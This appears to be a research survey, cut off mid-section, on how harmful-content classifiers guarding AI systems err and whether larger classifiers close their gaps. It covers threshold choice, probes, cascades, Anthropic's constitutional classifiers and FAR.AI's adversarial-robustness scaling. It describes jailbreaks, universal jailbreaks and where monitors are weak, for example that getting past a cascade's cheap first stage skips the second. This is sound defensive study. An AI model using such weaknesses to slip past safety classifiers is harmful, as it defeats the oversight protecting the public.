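# Residual gaps in harmful-content classifiers and the limits of scaling

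## What these classifiers do, how they err and what a residual gap is

A harmful-content classifier is a model that scores how harmful a user's message to an AI system is, or how harmful the system's response is. When the score is high enough, the surrounding software can refuse the request, cut the answer off, hand the request to a less capable model (a fallback) or queue it for human review. AI developers run classifiers alongside their models because training a model to refuse has not been enough. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get an answer the model would normally withhold. The strictest classifiers cover a few subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

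All of these classifiers let some dangerous technical content through and block some students, chemists and security engineers who mean no harm. When the same kind of dangerous content keeps getting through, whether a bigger classifier would fix the problem depends on why the content gets through.

The earliest filters matched text against lists of forbidden words, so they missed anything reworded. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured the same weakness in a keyword matcher for detecting refusals, which was rarely wrong when it flagged a refusal but missed those that used none of the stock phrases. Trained moderation models came next. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Moderation API gives text a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, and applies a threshold that OpenAI does not disclose. Meta's Llama Guard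 (2023) turned a general language model into an openly available moderator. Weapons-focused classifiers arrived in early 2025, when *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system that Anthropic had built around its Claude models. In automated tests, the system cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's own summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a week-long public challenge that followed, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on the system, and one entry was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a domain.

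### Where a classifier sits and how developers build one

A classifier can read the request, the answer or both. One that reads only the request can act before the model has produced anything, but it has to predict from the wording how the model will respond. One that reads only the answer can assess the text the model actually produces. Sharma and colleagues ran one of each. Their answer classifier updates its score after every token (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), so the system can stop an answer partway. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system stopped the answer too late to prevent a harmful disclosure in 1.17% of cases.

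An exchange classifier reads an answer together with the request that produced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, because some answers look harmless until they are read with the question. The terminology is not settled. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models that also tests several classifiers, uses "response classification" for the same task.

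Developers build classifiers in three ways. The simplest is to prompt a general language model with a written description of what is forbidden and ask whether a text violates it. Developers can then change the rule by editing the description. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost.

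A guard model is a separate language model trained for classification. Specialised training lets a small model do work that would otherwise require a larger prompted one, but it takes many examples. Sharma and colleagues generated theirs from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's illustration, the list permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. A language model wrote requests and answers for each entry, and the researchers translated, paraphrased and otherwise altered these to add variety, then trained the classifier on the results.

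Probes are far smaller. As a language model reads text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a tiny classifier that takes those numbers as its input. The linear version, which *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) traces to work by Alain and Bengio, amounts to a weighted sum. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the activations at the $n$ tokens of a request, the score is

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\Big),$$

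where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The protected model has already done the expensive part, so a probe costs next to nothing. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of theirs at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's.

These kinds of classifier can also be combined in a cascade, where one that needs little compute screens everything and passes doubtful cases to one that needs more. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight guard model, similarly suggests blocking content automatically when the model is confident and sending less certain cases to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

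### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most of these classifiers give content a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that people choose. A false positive is harmless content that the classifier flags, and a false negative, or miss, is harmful content that it doesn't flag. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless content that the classifier flags, and the detection rate (also known as recall or the true-positive rate) is the share of harmful content that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

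Where to set the threshold is partly a judgement about which users to inconvenience. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. They weighted a false positive on a harmless computer security question less than half as heavily as a miss, because they considered an occasional mistake there acceptable. Sharma and colleagues set their prototype for robustness above all, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a product. For the later version, they looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. They allowed looser limits of 5% on two other sets.

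The usual yardstick follows the same logic: fix the false-positive rate, then report the detection rate. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the procedure down. Collect a set $C$ of harmless examples, compute the score $s(x)$ of each, and choose the threshold that only a share $\alpha$ of them exceeds:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big),$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile. With $\alpha$ at 1%, one harmless example in a hundred lands above the line. The detection rate is then the share of harmful examples that land above it too.

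A comparison between a small classifier and a large one means little without this step. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows why. It varies only the threshold of one guard model and measures how many of 105 harmful requests the model catches at each setting.

| False-positive rate on WildChat | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 0% | 8% | 24% | 45% | 62% | 68% |

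If a developer tests a small classifier at a 2% false-positive rate and a large one at 5%, and the large one catches 17 percentage points more of the harmful content, the whole difference could come from the threshold. This guard model gains 17 points over the same range with no change in size.

Default thresholds hide the same problem. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, trained a safety classifier that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe content but also flagged 15.3% of safe content. With false positives limited to 1% of safe content, it caught only 13.8% of unsafe content.

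Summary scores can hide a classifier's errors. The F1 score, the standard figure for guard models, combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct. In *Exstill*, two guard models score within a point of each other on harmful content, yet the paper's own model flags 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the other flags more than twice as many. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that no company would tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues found cases in which a detector had a high AUROC but missed most attacks of one family at a strict false-positive limit.

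A classifier's false-positive rate depends on which harmless text it is measured on. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, then tested them on prompts from real users. For one detector, the actual rate was between about 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it was reading. Reworded prompts are harder still. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a probe and the guard model Llama Guard 3 each flagged more than a third of harmless reworded prompts at a common threshold, while the protected model refused only 4.5% of them.

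### Why very small false-positive rates matter

Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can block far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also blocks 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of the exchanges it blocks are harmful.

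These rates are realistic. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic. A flag rate on live traffic differs from a false-positive rate because it can include correct flags, which nobody has labelled. But the two are nearly equal when harm is this rare. In the example, the classifier flags 0.1009% of all exchanges and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

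A developer cannot simply lower the threshold until the misses disappear, because the classifier would block too many harmless exchanges. If the guard model from the sweep were run on this traffic, raising its false positive rate from 1% to 5% would catch 38 more of the 100 harmful exchanges but block 400,000 more harmless ones, over 10,000 for each extra catch. A cascade or a fallback makes false positives less disruptive, because a flag leads to a second look or a weaker answer instead of a refusal, but this still requires more computation or lowers the quality of the answer.

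The figure of 10 misses may also be misleading, because the example treats harmful exchanges as if they arrived at random, while a determined attacker tries again. If each of ten attempts had an independent 90% chance of detection, the chance that at least one got through would be $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Real attempts are not independent (a classifier that catches one version of a request will often catch the next), and a developer can suspend an account that is flagged repeatedly. Still, a 90% detection rate on a fixed test set does not mean that the classifier stops 90% of attackers.

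### Four different things called scaling

When people say that scaling improved a classifier, they may mean any of four changes. The most literal is adding parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and the usual measure of its size. The second is adding training data. The third is augmentation, which makes additional examples from existing ones, for instance by translation or paraphrase, and so adds variety but not new subject matter. The fourth is using more computation per decision, either by letting the classifier reason at length before it decides or by using a cascade that applies more computation to doubtful cases. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, about 10% of traffic went on to the more computationally intensive second stage.

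Sharma and colleagues varied parameters, training data and augmentation separately, at fixed false-positive rates, and detection generally rose with each. Outside such experiments, these factors tend to change together, and people then credit or blame size for effects that have other causes. For example, Anthropic's prototype, which refused 44% of traffic, used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later version used the smaller and cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with better data and recalibrated thresholds, and it let fewer attacks through while refusing about 1.74% of traffic. The attacks came from people who had been trying to break the prototype, so the comparison somewhat favors the later version. Even so, these two systems alone give no reason to think that classifiers should be larger. Similarly, among open guard models, Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scores 13 to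 15 F1 points lower than a 4-billion-parameter guard model in English in *Exstill*'s tests, and the gap is larger in other languages.

More computation per decision can even reduce detection at low false-positive rates. When Chegini and colleagues switched off the written reasoning in their classifier, detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 13.8% to 40.0%, although overall accuracy fell. They argue that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1 even when the classifier is wrong, so no threshold can separate confident false positives from confident correct detections.

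### Five causes of a residual gap

A residual gap is a kind of harmful content that a classifier still misses after training and tuning, at a tolerable false-positive rate. Unlike ordinary errors, which are scattered across subjects, the misses in a gap are concentrated in one subject, so an attacker can exploit the gap repeatedly. Gaps have at least five possible causes, which call for different repairs.

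The classifier may be too small to have the capacity to make the distinction. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness. A developer who cannot tolerate these false positives has to raise the threshold for flagging content, and the classifier then misses some dangerous chemistry.

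A classifier can also err because it has seen too few examples of a distinction it could learn. The guard model in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* caught 24% of harmful requests at 1% false positives, and 89% after further training. Some of that gain came from flagging more prompts overall, because false positives on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. But the original model caught only 62% at a threshold that gave it a comparable 8.0% on XSTest, so the training also seems to have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

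Sometimes the rule is unclear. Suppose it forbids "help with dangerous chemicals", and a warehouse manager asks how to store chlorine safely. One person labels the request harmful, another labels it harmless, and the classifier learns from both. A larger classifier will only learn their disagreement more accurately. Sharma and colleagues found that spelling out the harmless categories in the constitution improved robustness by over 40%. Their test removed the training examples for those categories too, so part of the effect may come from having less data. Dual-use content, such as biology useful for both vaccine research and weapons, is harder still, because the people writing the rule may disagree about what it should forbid.

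A classifier can also lack information that the decision requires. "Yes, the second one, and keep it cold" might be advice about vaccines or about something dangerous, and a classifier that reads only the answer cannot distinguish the two, however large it is. Irreducible error is the error that remains even for the best possible classifier, but it is irreducible only for a particular input. If the classifier also reads the question, the ambiguity may disappear. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier does this, and testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as in the earlier system. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model that the new design also used on the answers.

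The last cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes was trained only on short requests, and it missed 87.88% of the attacks in very long inputs. A probe of the same design missed only 1.34% when its training included long inputs, so the design evidently had enough capacity to detect them. However, the second probe flagged 1.17% of harmless long inputs, while the first had flagged none. The remedy resembles the one for thin data, but a shift is easier to overlook because a test set that resembles the training data won't reveal it.

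Of these causes, only too little capacity comes directly from a classifier being too small. A larger classifier may help indirectly with some of the others. It usually has broader knowledge from its original training, which could make up for missing examples, and Kramár and colleagues regard large language models as inherently more robust to distribution shift. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger request classifiers lost less performance on unfamiliar attacks. Size seems much less likely to help when a rule is unclear or when the classifier never received the question. The experiments and deployed systems of 2025 and 2026 test this distinction.

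## Two experiments that varied the size of the classifier

To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train classifiers of several sizes on the same examples, change as little else as possible, and attack them all. Two groups had published such experiments by 2025. Anthropic tested weapons classifiers and found that detection rose with size. FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, tested spam filters and other simple classifiers, and found that size reliably improved protection only after the classifiers had also been trained on attacks.

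### Five sizes at Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues could hold the training data fixed because they had generated it themselves. Their chemical-weapons constitution has a short list of forbidden subjects and a much longer list of permitted ones. The permitted list covers the chemistry of soap and cooking, gardening advice, and harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. Including those harmful subjects teaches the classifier to flag one kind of harm instead of anything that sounds bad.

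Anthropic had not trained the model that wrote the training examples from these lists to refuse requests, which is called a "helpful-only" model. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers also added ordinary harmless text from outside contractors. Because the constitution supplies the labels, this method produces a lot of data quickly. But the classifier may learn patterns specific to the model that wrote the examples, so its performance on attacks that don't resemble those examples is important.

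For that test, the researchers assembled jailbreak attempts on ten chemical-weapons questions and kept those that drew harmful answers from an unprotected model. They set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. Some of these techniques were entirely new, and some specifically targeted systems with classifiers.

The classifiers came from five snapshots of different sizes in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet series. All five had the same amount of classifier training data and the same hyperparameters (training settings). At fixed false-positive limits, detection consistently rose with size. Detection also dropped less on the unfamiliar attacks for the larger request classifiers. This second result matters more for residual gaps, because attackers look for whatever the training left out.

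There is no such evidence for answer classifiers, which did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations. The attacks were new to a classifier that reads requests, but the answers they produced may not have looked new to one that reads answers. Some of the jailbreaks may also have made the protected model's answers worse and therefore more suspicious.

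The published curves average over many attacks on only ten questions. A classifier can catch more on average while consistently missing one kind of request, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger classifier would close any particular gap. The paper comes closest to testing one in its work on chemistry exam questions, where Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the false positives to limited capability. However, they compared classifiers of different sizes with robustness held at 20%, far below what anyone would want from a weapons classifier, and the trend might differ at a stricter setting.

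Besides increasing size, training on more data helped. Detection improved substantially when the team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku classifiers on larger portions of the data. In a separate test that used a quarter of the data, adding more kinds of augmentation generally raised detection too. Classifiers did best when they started from a model that had only been through pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers suspect that later training as an assistant leaves behind a broader notion of harm, for example that all talk of explosives is dangerous, and that this conflicts with a narrow rule about chemical weapons.

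Training could matter more than size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the rule and up to 32 worked examples, did not match the smaller Haiku classifiers trained on the full dataset.

### A smaller system with far fewer refusals

Of the two complete systems in the paper, the one with smaller classifiers was far more usable, which seems at first to contradict the size experiment.

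| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, after pretraining only |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Harmless categories in the constitution | Few or none | Many |
| Training data and augmentation | Less | More |
| Automatically written attacks in the training data | Yes | No |
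| Priority when setting thresholds | Robustness | Detection within false-positive limits |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Main test | Human attackers | Automated attacks |

Anthropic invited 405 red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to test the prototype through a bug-bounty programme. About 183 took an active part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten weapons questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. When the researchers required the full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the most successful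 participant got answers to six across all their reports.

This is a strong result for the prototype, but a system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic will stop many attackers simply because it refuses so many requests, including those from students. The bounty also tested only one size of classifier, so it can't show whether a smaller one would have resisted attacks equally well.

The Haiku version from the previous section refused about 1.74% of traffic and covered the prototype's broader subject, so most of the drop from 44% came from something other than the narrower subject. Size can't explain the drop either, since the classifiers got smaller. The remaining possible causes are the data, the thresholds and the training settings. Sharma and colleagues did not publish a version that changed only one of these, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

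The added refusals also fall unevenly across topics. The figure of 0.38 points comes from 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, most of which presumably had nothing to do with chemistry. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the same classifiers blocked 3.4% beyond what the model refused by itself, about nine times as much.

The five-size experiment suggests that a larger classifier with the same improved data and thresholds would have done even better, so these results don't show that size is useless.

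### Reusing the large model instead of building a small one

Larger classifiers cost more to run. Even with the smaller Haiku, the later system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model it protected. In a 2025 follow-up, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues asked whether a classifier could get the benefits of a large model without that expense. They used the same Claude 3 Sonnet family as the five-size experiment. The largest model also stood in for the protected model, and the four smaller ones cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run.

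All of the classifiers took only requests as input and were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from the bug bounty that had drawn a harmful answer.

The researchers scored the classifiers with a log-space AUROC. In ordinary AUROC, the range of false-positive rates between 0.1% and 1%, where a real product might operate, makes up less than a hundredth of the total. The log-space version spaces the false-positive rates logarithmically and considers only those from 0.1% to 10%. Up to a constant factor, it is

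$$\int_{-3}^{-1} D(10^{u})\,du,$$

where $D(f)$ is the detection rate at false-positive rate $f$. The range from 0.1% to 1% now accounts for half of the scale. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues preferred this to the detection rate at a single point, which they found too noisy.

The full-size classifier did best, as expected. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers also tried retraining only the last one, sharing the rest with the protected model. This classifier came surprisingly close to the fully retrained one and slightly outperformed the separate classifier that cost 25% as much, at an illustrative cost of 4.25%. (Anthropic keeps the architecture secret, so the paper gives no true cost.) Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear further gain, as any difference was within the noise between training runs.

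Probes used even less compute. The better ones performed between the 2% and 9% models. The worst one averaged the activations over the whole prompt and did worse than even the 0.6% model, because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage. Anthropic's later *Constitutional Classifiers++* also found that a probe could nearly match a small separate classifier.

The partly retrained classifiers performed about as well as much smaller models on examples like those in the training data, but far better on the test set, which contained unfamiliar attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute this to the larger model underneath. If they are right, what helps with unfamiliar attacks is mainly what the model learned in pretraining, and a classifier can use that without retraining many parameters. The benefit of a bigger classifier would then depend partly on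 which model's activations it uses.

The study also tested cascades. If the first stage costs $C_1$, the second costs $C_2$, and a share $f$ of harmless requests goes on to the second stage, the average cost for harmless traffic is

$$C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the large classifier and forwards 5% of harmless requests to it, the cascade uses about 5.1% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The best cascades cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection. Some did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed some of the second's false positives.

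In both Anthropic studies, the apparent effect of model size may partly be an effect of pretraining data. According to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the smaller models had each been pretrained on an amount of data proportional to their size. The five-size experiment held the classifier training data fixed, but its models came from the same family, so the larger ones had probably also been pretrained on more data. The researchers acknowledge that longer training, or training a small model to imitate a large one, could favour small classifiers.

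### FAR.AI's classifiers before they trained on attacks

FAR.AI's study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), avoids that problem. It used ten models from the Pythia family, all pretrained on the same public text. As classifiers, they ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, a factor of about 1,500. The researchers also tested models from Qwen2.5, a more capable family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

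Each model learned one of six tasks from 20,000 examples. Two tasks were ordinary text classification: spotting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. In two others, the model picked the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. The last two were artificial: checking whether two passwords matched and finding the longer of two words. The researchers then ran three automated attacks of different strengths. They counted an attack as successful if it made the classifier misclassify an example it had previously got right.

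Size made little difference to accuracy on ordinary text for some of these tasks. The smallest Pythia model was at least 98% accurate on spam and the largest at least 99%. Under attack, the effect of size varied widely. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size did not appear to help. With Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

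*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier post on the project, suggests an explanation. Training finds one of many solutions that work about equally well on clean text. Some of these also resist attacks, but if training never includes an attack, nothing steers it towards them, so chance plays a large part in how robust the model is. In the early experiments, a different random starting point or a slightly earlier snapshot of the same pretrained model could change robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase did.

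A developer who compares two classifiers of different sizes, with one training run for each, could easily mistake luck for evidence that size helps or hurts. Comparing them on clean text won't reveal the problem, because both may look excellent.

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) found an even sharper split between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack in hate-speech moderation. Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters had accuracies of 65%, 74% and 79% on one dataset. Under one combined attack, these fell to 43%, 24% and 20%, so the order reversed. The smallest model's 43% is misleading, because it labelled nearly everything hateful and so got the hateful examples right by default. But the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models had less of this bias, and accuracy under attack was still lower for the larger of the two.

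Larger models did perform better on one of FAR.AI's tests, which measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests. These models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think this explains the difference. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) extends the pattern to a larger model. Its stronger attacks succeeded 70.8% of the time against the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 51.2% against the 7-billion one and 12.6% against the 72-billion one. However, for all twelve models it tested, the stronger attacks multiplied the odds of success by roughly 6 to 18 compared with plain requests, with only weak evidence that the increase was larger for small models. A tenfold increase in the odds turns a 2% success rate into 17%, so a large model that refuses nearly all plain requests may still be seriously vulnerable to stronger attacks. Both results concern a model's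 own refusals, and a separate classifier might behave differently.

### Training on attacks

FAR.AI next used adversarial training on its classifiers, in which a model learns from successful and unsuccessful attacks on itself. In each round, the researchers attacked the current version of the classifier and added 200 attacked examples, with their correct labels, to a growing pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean text.

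On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, the rate fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved. So even the small models had enough capacity to resist these particular attacks once they were trained on the right examples.

The larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round cost more, and overall they used more computation to reach the same level. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, put a number on this by reanalysing FAR.AI's public data for the Pythia models. In his estimate, the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as

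$$C(N) \propto N^{0.60},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computation for its defence. If each round costs ten times as much, it would need only about 40% as many rounds. Canale's paper is a single-author preprint and he describes this as a measurement of one proxy for one risk, but it makes FAR.AI's trade-off concrete.

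The best size for a classifier depends on where the training examples come from. If software can generate attacks cheaply, a developer might do better to train a small classifier for longer. If people have to find the attacks, as in a bug bounty, examples are scarce, and a larger classifier that learns more from each one could be worth the extra expense.

Real attackers also use methods that were not in the training data. Howe and colleagues found that training on a strong attack protected models of all sizes against a weaker one. When they changed the strong attack slightly, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they changed it further, no model kept its protection reliably. Greater size therefore helped the defence carry over to new attacks, but only up to a point. Anthropic found something similar with its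 larger request classifiers.

Training on a weak attack gave a different result. It cut the strong attack's success rate against the small models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped the larger models less. The 2024 post, which covered models up to about 1 billion parameters and described its results as preliminary, had reported that only the larger models benefited. This change is a reason not to rely heavily on any single curve from these experiments.

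### When attackers and defenders both spend more

An attacker can also use more computation. FAR.AI found that the success rate $\rho$ usually rose smoothly with the computation $\kappa$ spent on each attack, roughly following

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = c\,\kappa^{a}.$$

Doubling the attacker's computation multiplies the odds of success by $2^a$. Larger models often had a smaller $a$, so extra computation helped the attacker less, though this did not hold for every task and attack.

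To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate at 2% on the spam task. They then asked how much computation an attacker needs to reach it, given how much the defender has spent on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes the results lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = k_N D^{s}.$$

Here $A$ is the attacker's computation per example and $D$ is the defender's training computation, both as a fraction of the computation used to pretrain the model. The constant $k_N$ depends on the model's size. The exponent $s$ was below 1 at every size tested. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who doubled $D$ would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%, and an attacker who also doubled computation would more than offset that increase. The attacker's advantage was larger when the attack differed from the one used in training.

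The argument that defence might win in the long run depends on $k_N$. As the models grew, the whole line moved upwards, so the attacker needed relatively more compute to overcome the same relative amount of defence compute. If this continued indefinitely, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a conditional projection, and the largest model they adversarially trained had 11.6 billion parameters.

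At any fixed classifier size, the attacker gains when both sides spend more, so the defender has to keep enlarging the classifier as well as training it. But developers want classifiers to be much smaller than the models they protect, because the classifiers run on so much traffic. Reusing the protected model's layers in the classifier could ease this conflict, though it could also create a new weakness, because the classifier would then share most of its workings with the model the attacker is already trying to manipulate.

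The comparison leaves out factors that would change the balance between attacker and defender. The defender trains once, while FAR.AI's attacker has to run a new attack for every example. A universal jailbreak would let an attacker reuse the same work across many questions. However, FAR.AI's strongest attack requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial system don't have.

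### Realistic content or adaptive attackers, but not both

Anthropic's size comparison used realistic content, but it tested all five classifiers on the same fixed set of attacks. Nobody searched for weaknesses particular to each classifier, which people would presumably find if they tried. The follow-up on low-compute monitors has the same limitation, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The red teamers whose prompts they reused had attacked other classifiers on other models, without any knowledge of the probes or retrained layers. A cascade may be especially vulnerable, because if an attacker can reliably get past the low-compute first stage, the attack never reaches the second.

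FAR.AI did attack each model afresh after each round of training, so its results are better evidence about attackers who adapt, but its tasks are much further from weapons classification. Attacking a spam filter doesn't change whether an email is spam, whereas someone seeking dangerous chemistry can ask for something slightly different and still find the answer useful. Its most relevant task was comparing harmless conversations, but no model reached even 75% accuracy on that before any attack.

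The best support for larger classifiers therefore comes from two partial tests. In both, larger models given suitable training were more robust to attacks somewhat unlike those they had trained on. Neither experiment shows that a larger weapons classifier would keep this advantage against people who had weeks to study it.

Anthropic also built, tested and reported on its own classifiers. It published unflattering results, including the 44% refusal rate and a software fault that briefly let participants read text after the classifier had flagged it. But it did not disclose how many parameters the five models had, so outsiders can see the direction of the trend in the graphs but can't properly fit a curve to predict the gain from a still larger model. FAR.AI released its code and data, which allowed Canale to reanalyse its results, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same for the five weapons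 classifiers.

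## Comparisons of open guard models of different sizes

Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's size comparison, but they can compare open guard models, which developers often release in two or three sizes. Researchers who have benchmarked these models disagree about whether size helps. In two papers from 2025, smaller guards beat larger ones from the same family. In a third, from August 2026, the larger guards did better, including some of the same models tested in the 2025 papers.

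### One pair of guards, three benchmarks

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples based on more than 150 safety policies from eight fields, including finance, education and cybersecurity. Language models wrote the examples, some of which broke a rule while others were harmless but on the same topics. One of the paper's findings is titled "Model Scaling Stagnation". Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.485 with 1 billion parameters (1B) and 0.423 with 8 billion, and IBM's Granite Guardian scored 0.774 at 3B and 0.749 at 5B.

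The same finding does not cover Google's ShieldGemma, because both of its sizes did poorly. But the 9B ShieldGemma scored higher than the 2B in all twelve columns of the published results. So the larger model did better in one of the three families and had a lower average score in the other two.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts and reported "inverse scaling" for both Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, meaning that the smaller of the two models in each family did better. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on English and Chinese text, including the same four models, and found the opposite for those four.

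| | Young: accuracy | Kang and colleagues: average F1 | Wu and colleagues: F1 on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 59.9% | 48.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 48.4% | 42.3% | 73.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 62.4% | Left out | 49.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 54.7% | Left out | 60.5% |

The differences in the first column are unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals of the two sizes don't overlap in either family.

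### Scores that reward flagging more

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that a guard labels correctly. If a share $h$ of the prompts is harmful, a guard with detection rate $D$ and false-positive rate $F$ has an accuracy of

$$hD + (1-h)(1-F).$$

In Young's test set, 935 of the 1,445 prompts are harmful, so $h$ is about 65%. A guard that flagged every prompt would also score 65%. Seven of the ten guards scored lower, including all four in the table.

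The 1B Llama Guard caught 57.6% of the harmful prompts and flagged 35.9% of the harmless ones, while the 8B version caught 21.8% and flagged 2.7%. The 1B model is more accurate on this test because so many of the prompts are harmful. At the same rates, the 8B model would be more accurate on any test with fewer than about 48% harmful prompts. It would be much more accurate on real traffic, yet still miss almost four-fifths of the harmful requests. Only a comparison at the same false-positive rate would show which model better distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

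Young's ShieldGemma result is harder to dismiss. The 2B model caught 44.9% of harmful prompts and the 9B model caught 32.2%, with false-positive rates of 5.7% and 4.1% respectively. A slightly looser threshold for the 2B model could explain part of that gap, though 13 points would be a lot to explain this way.

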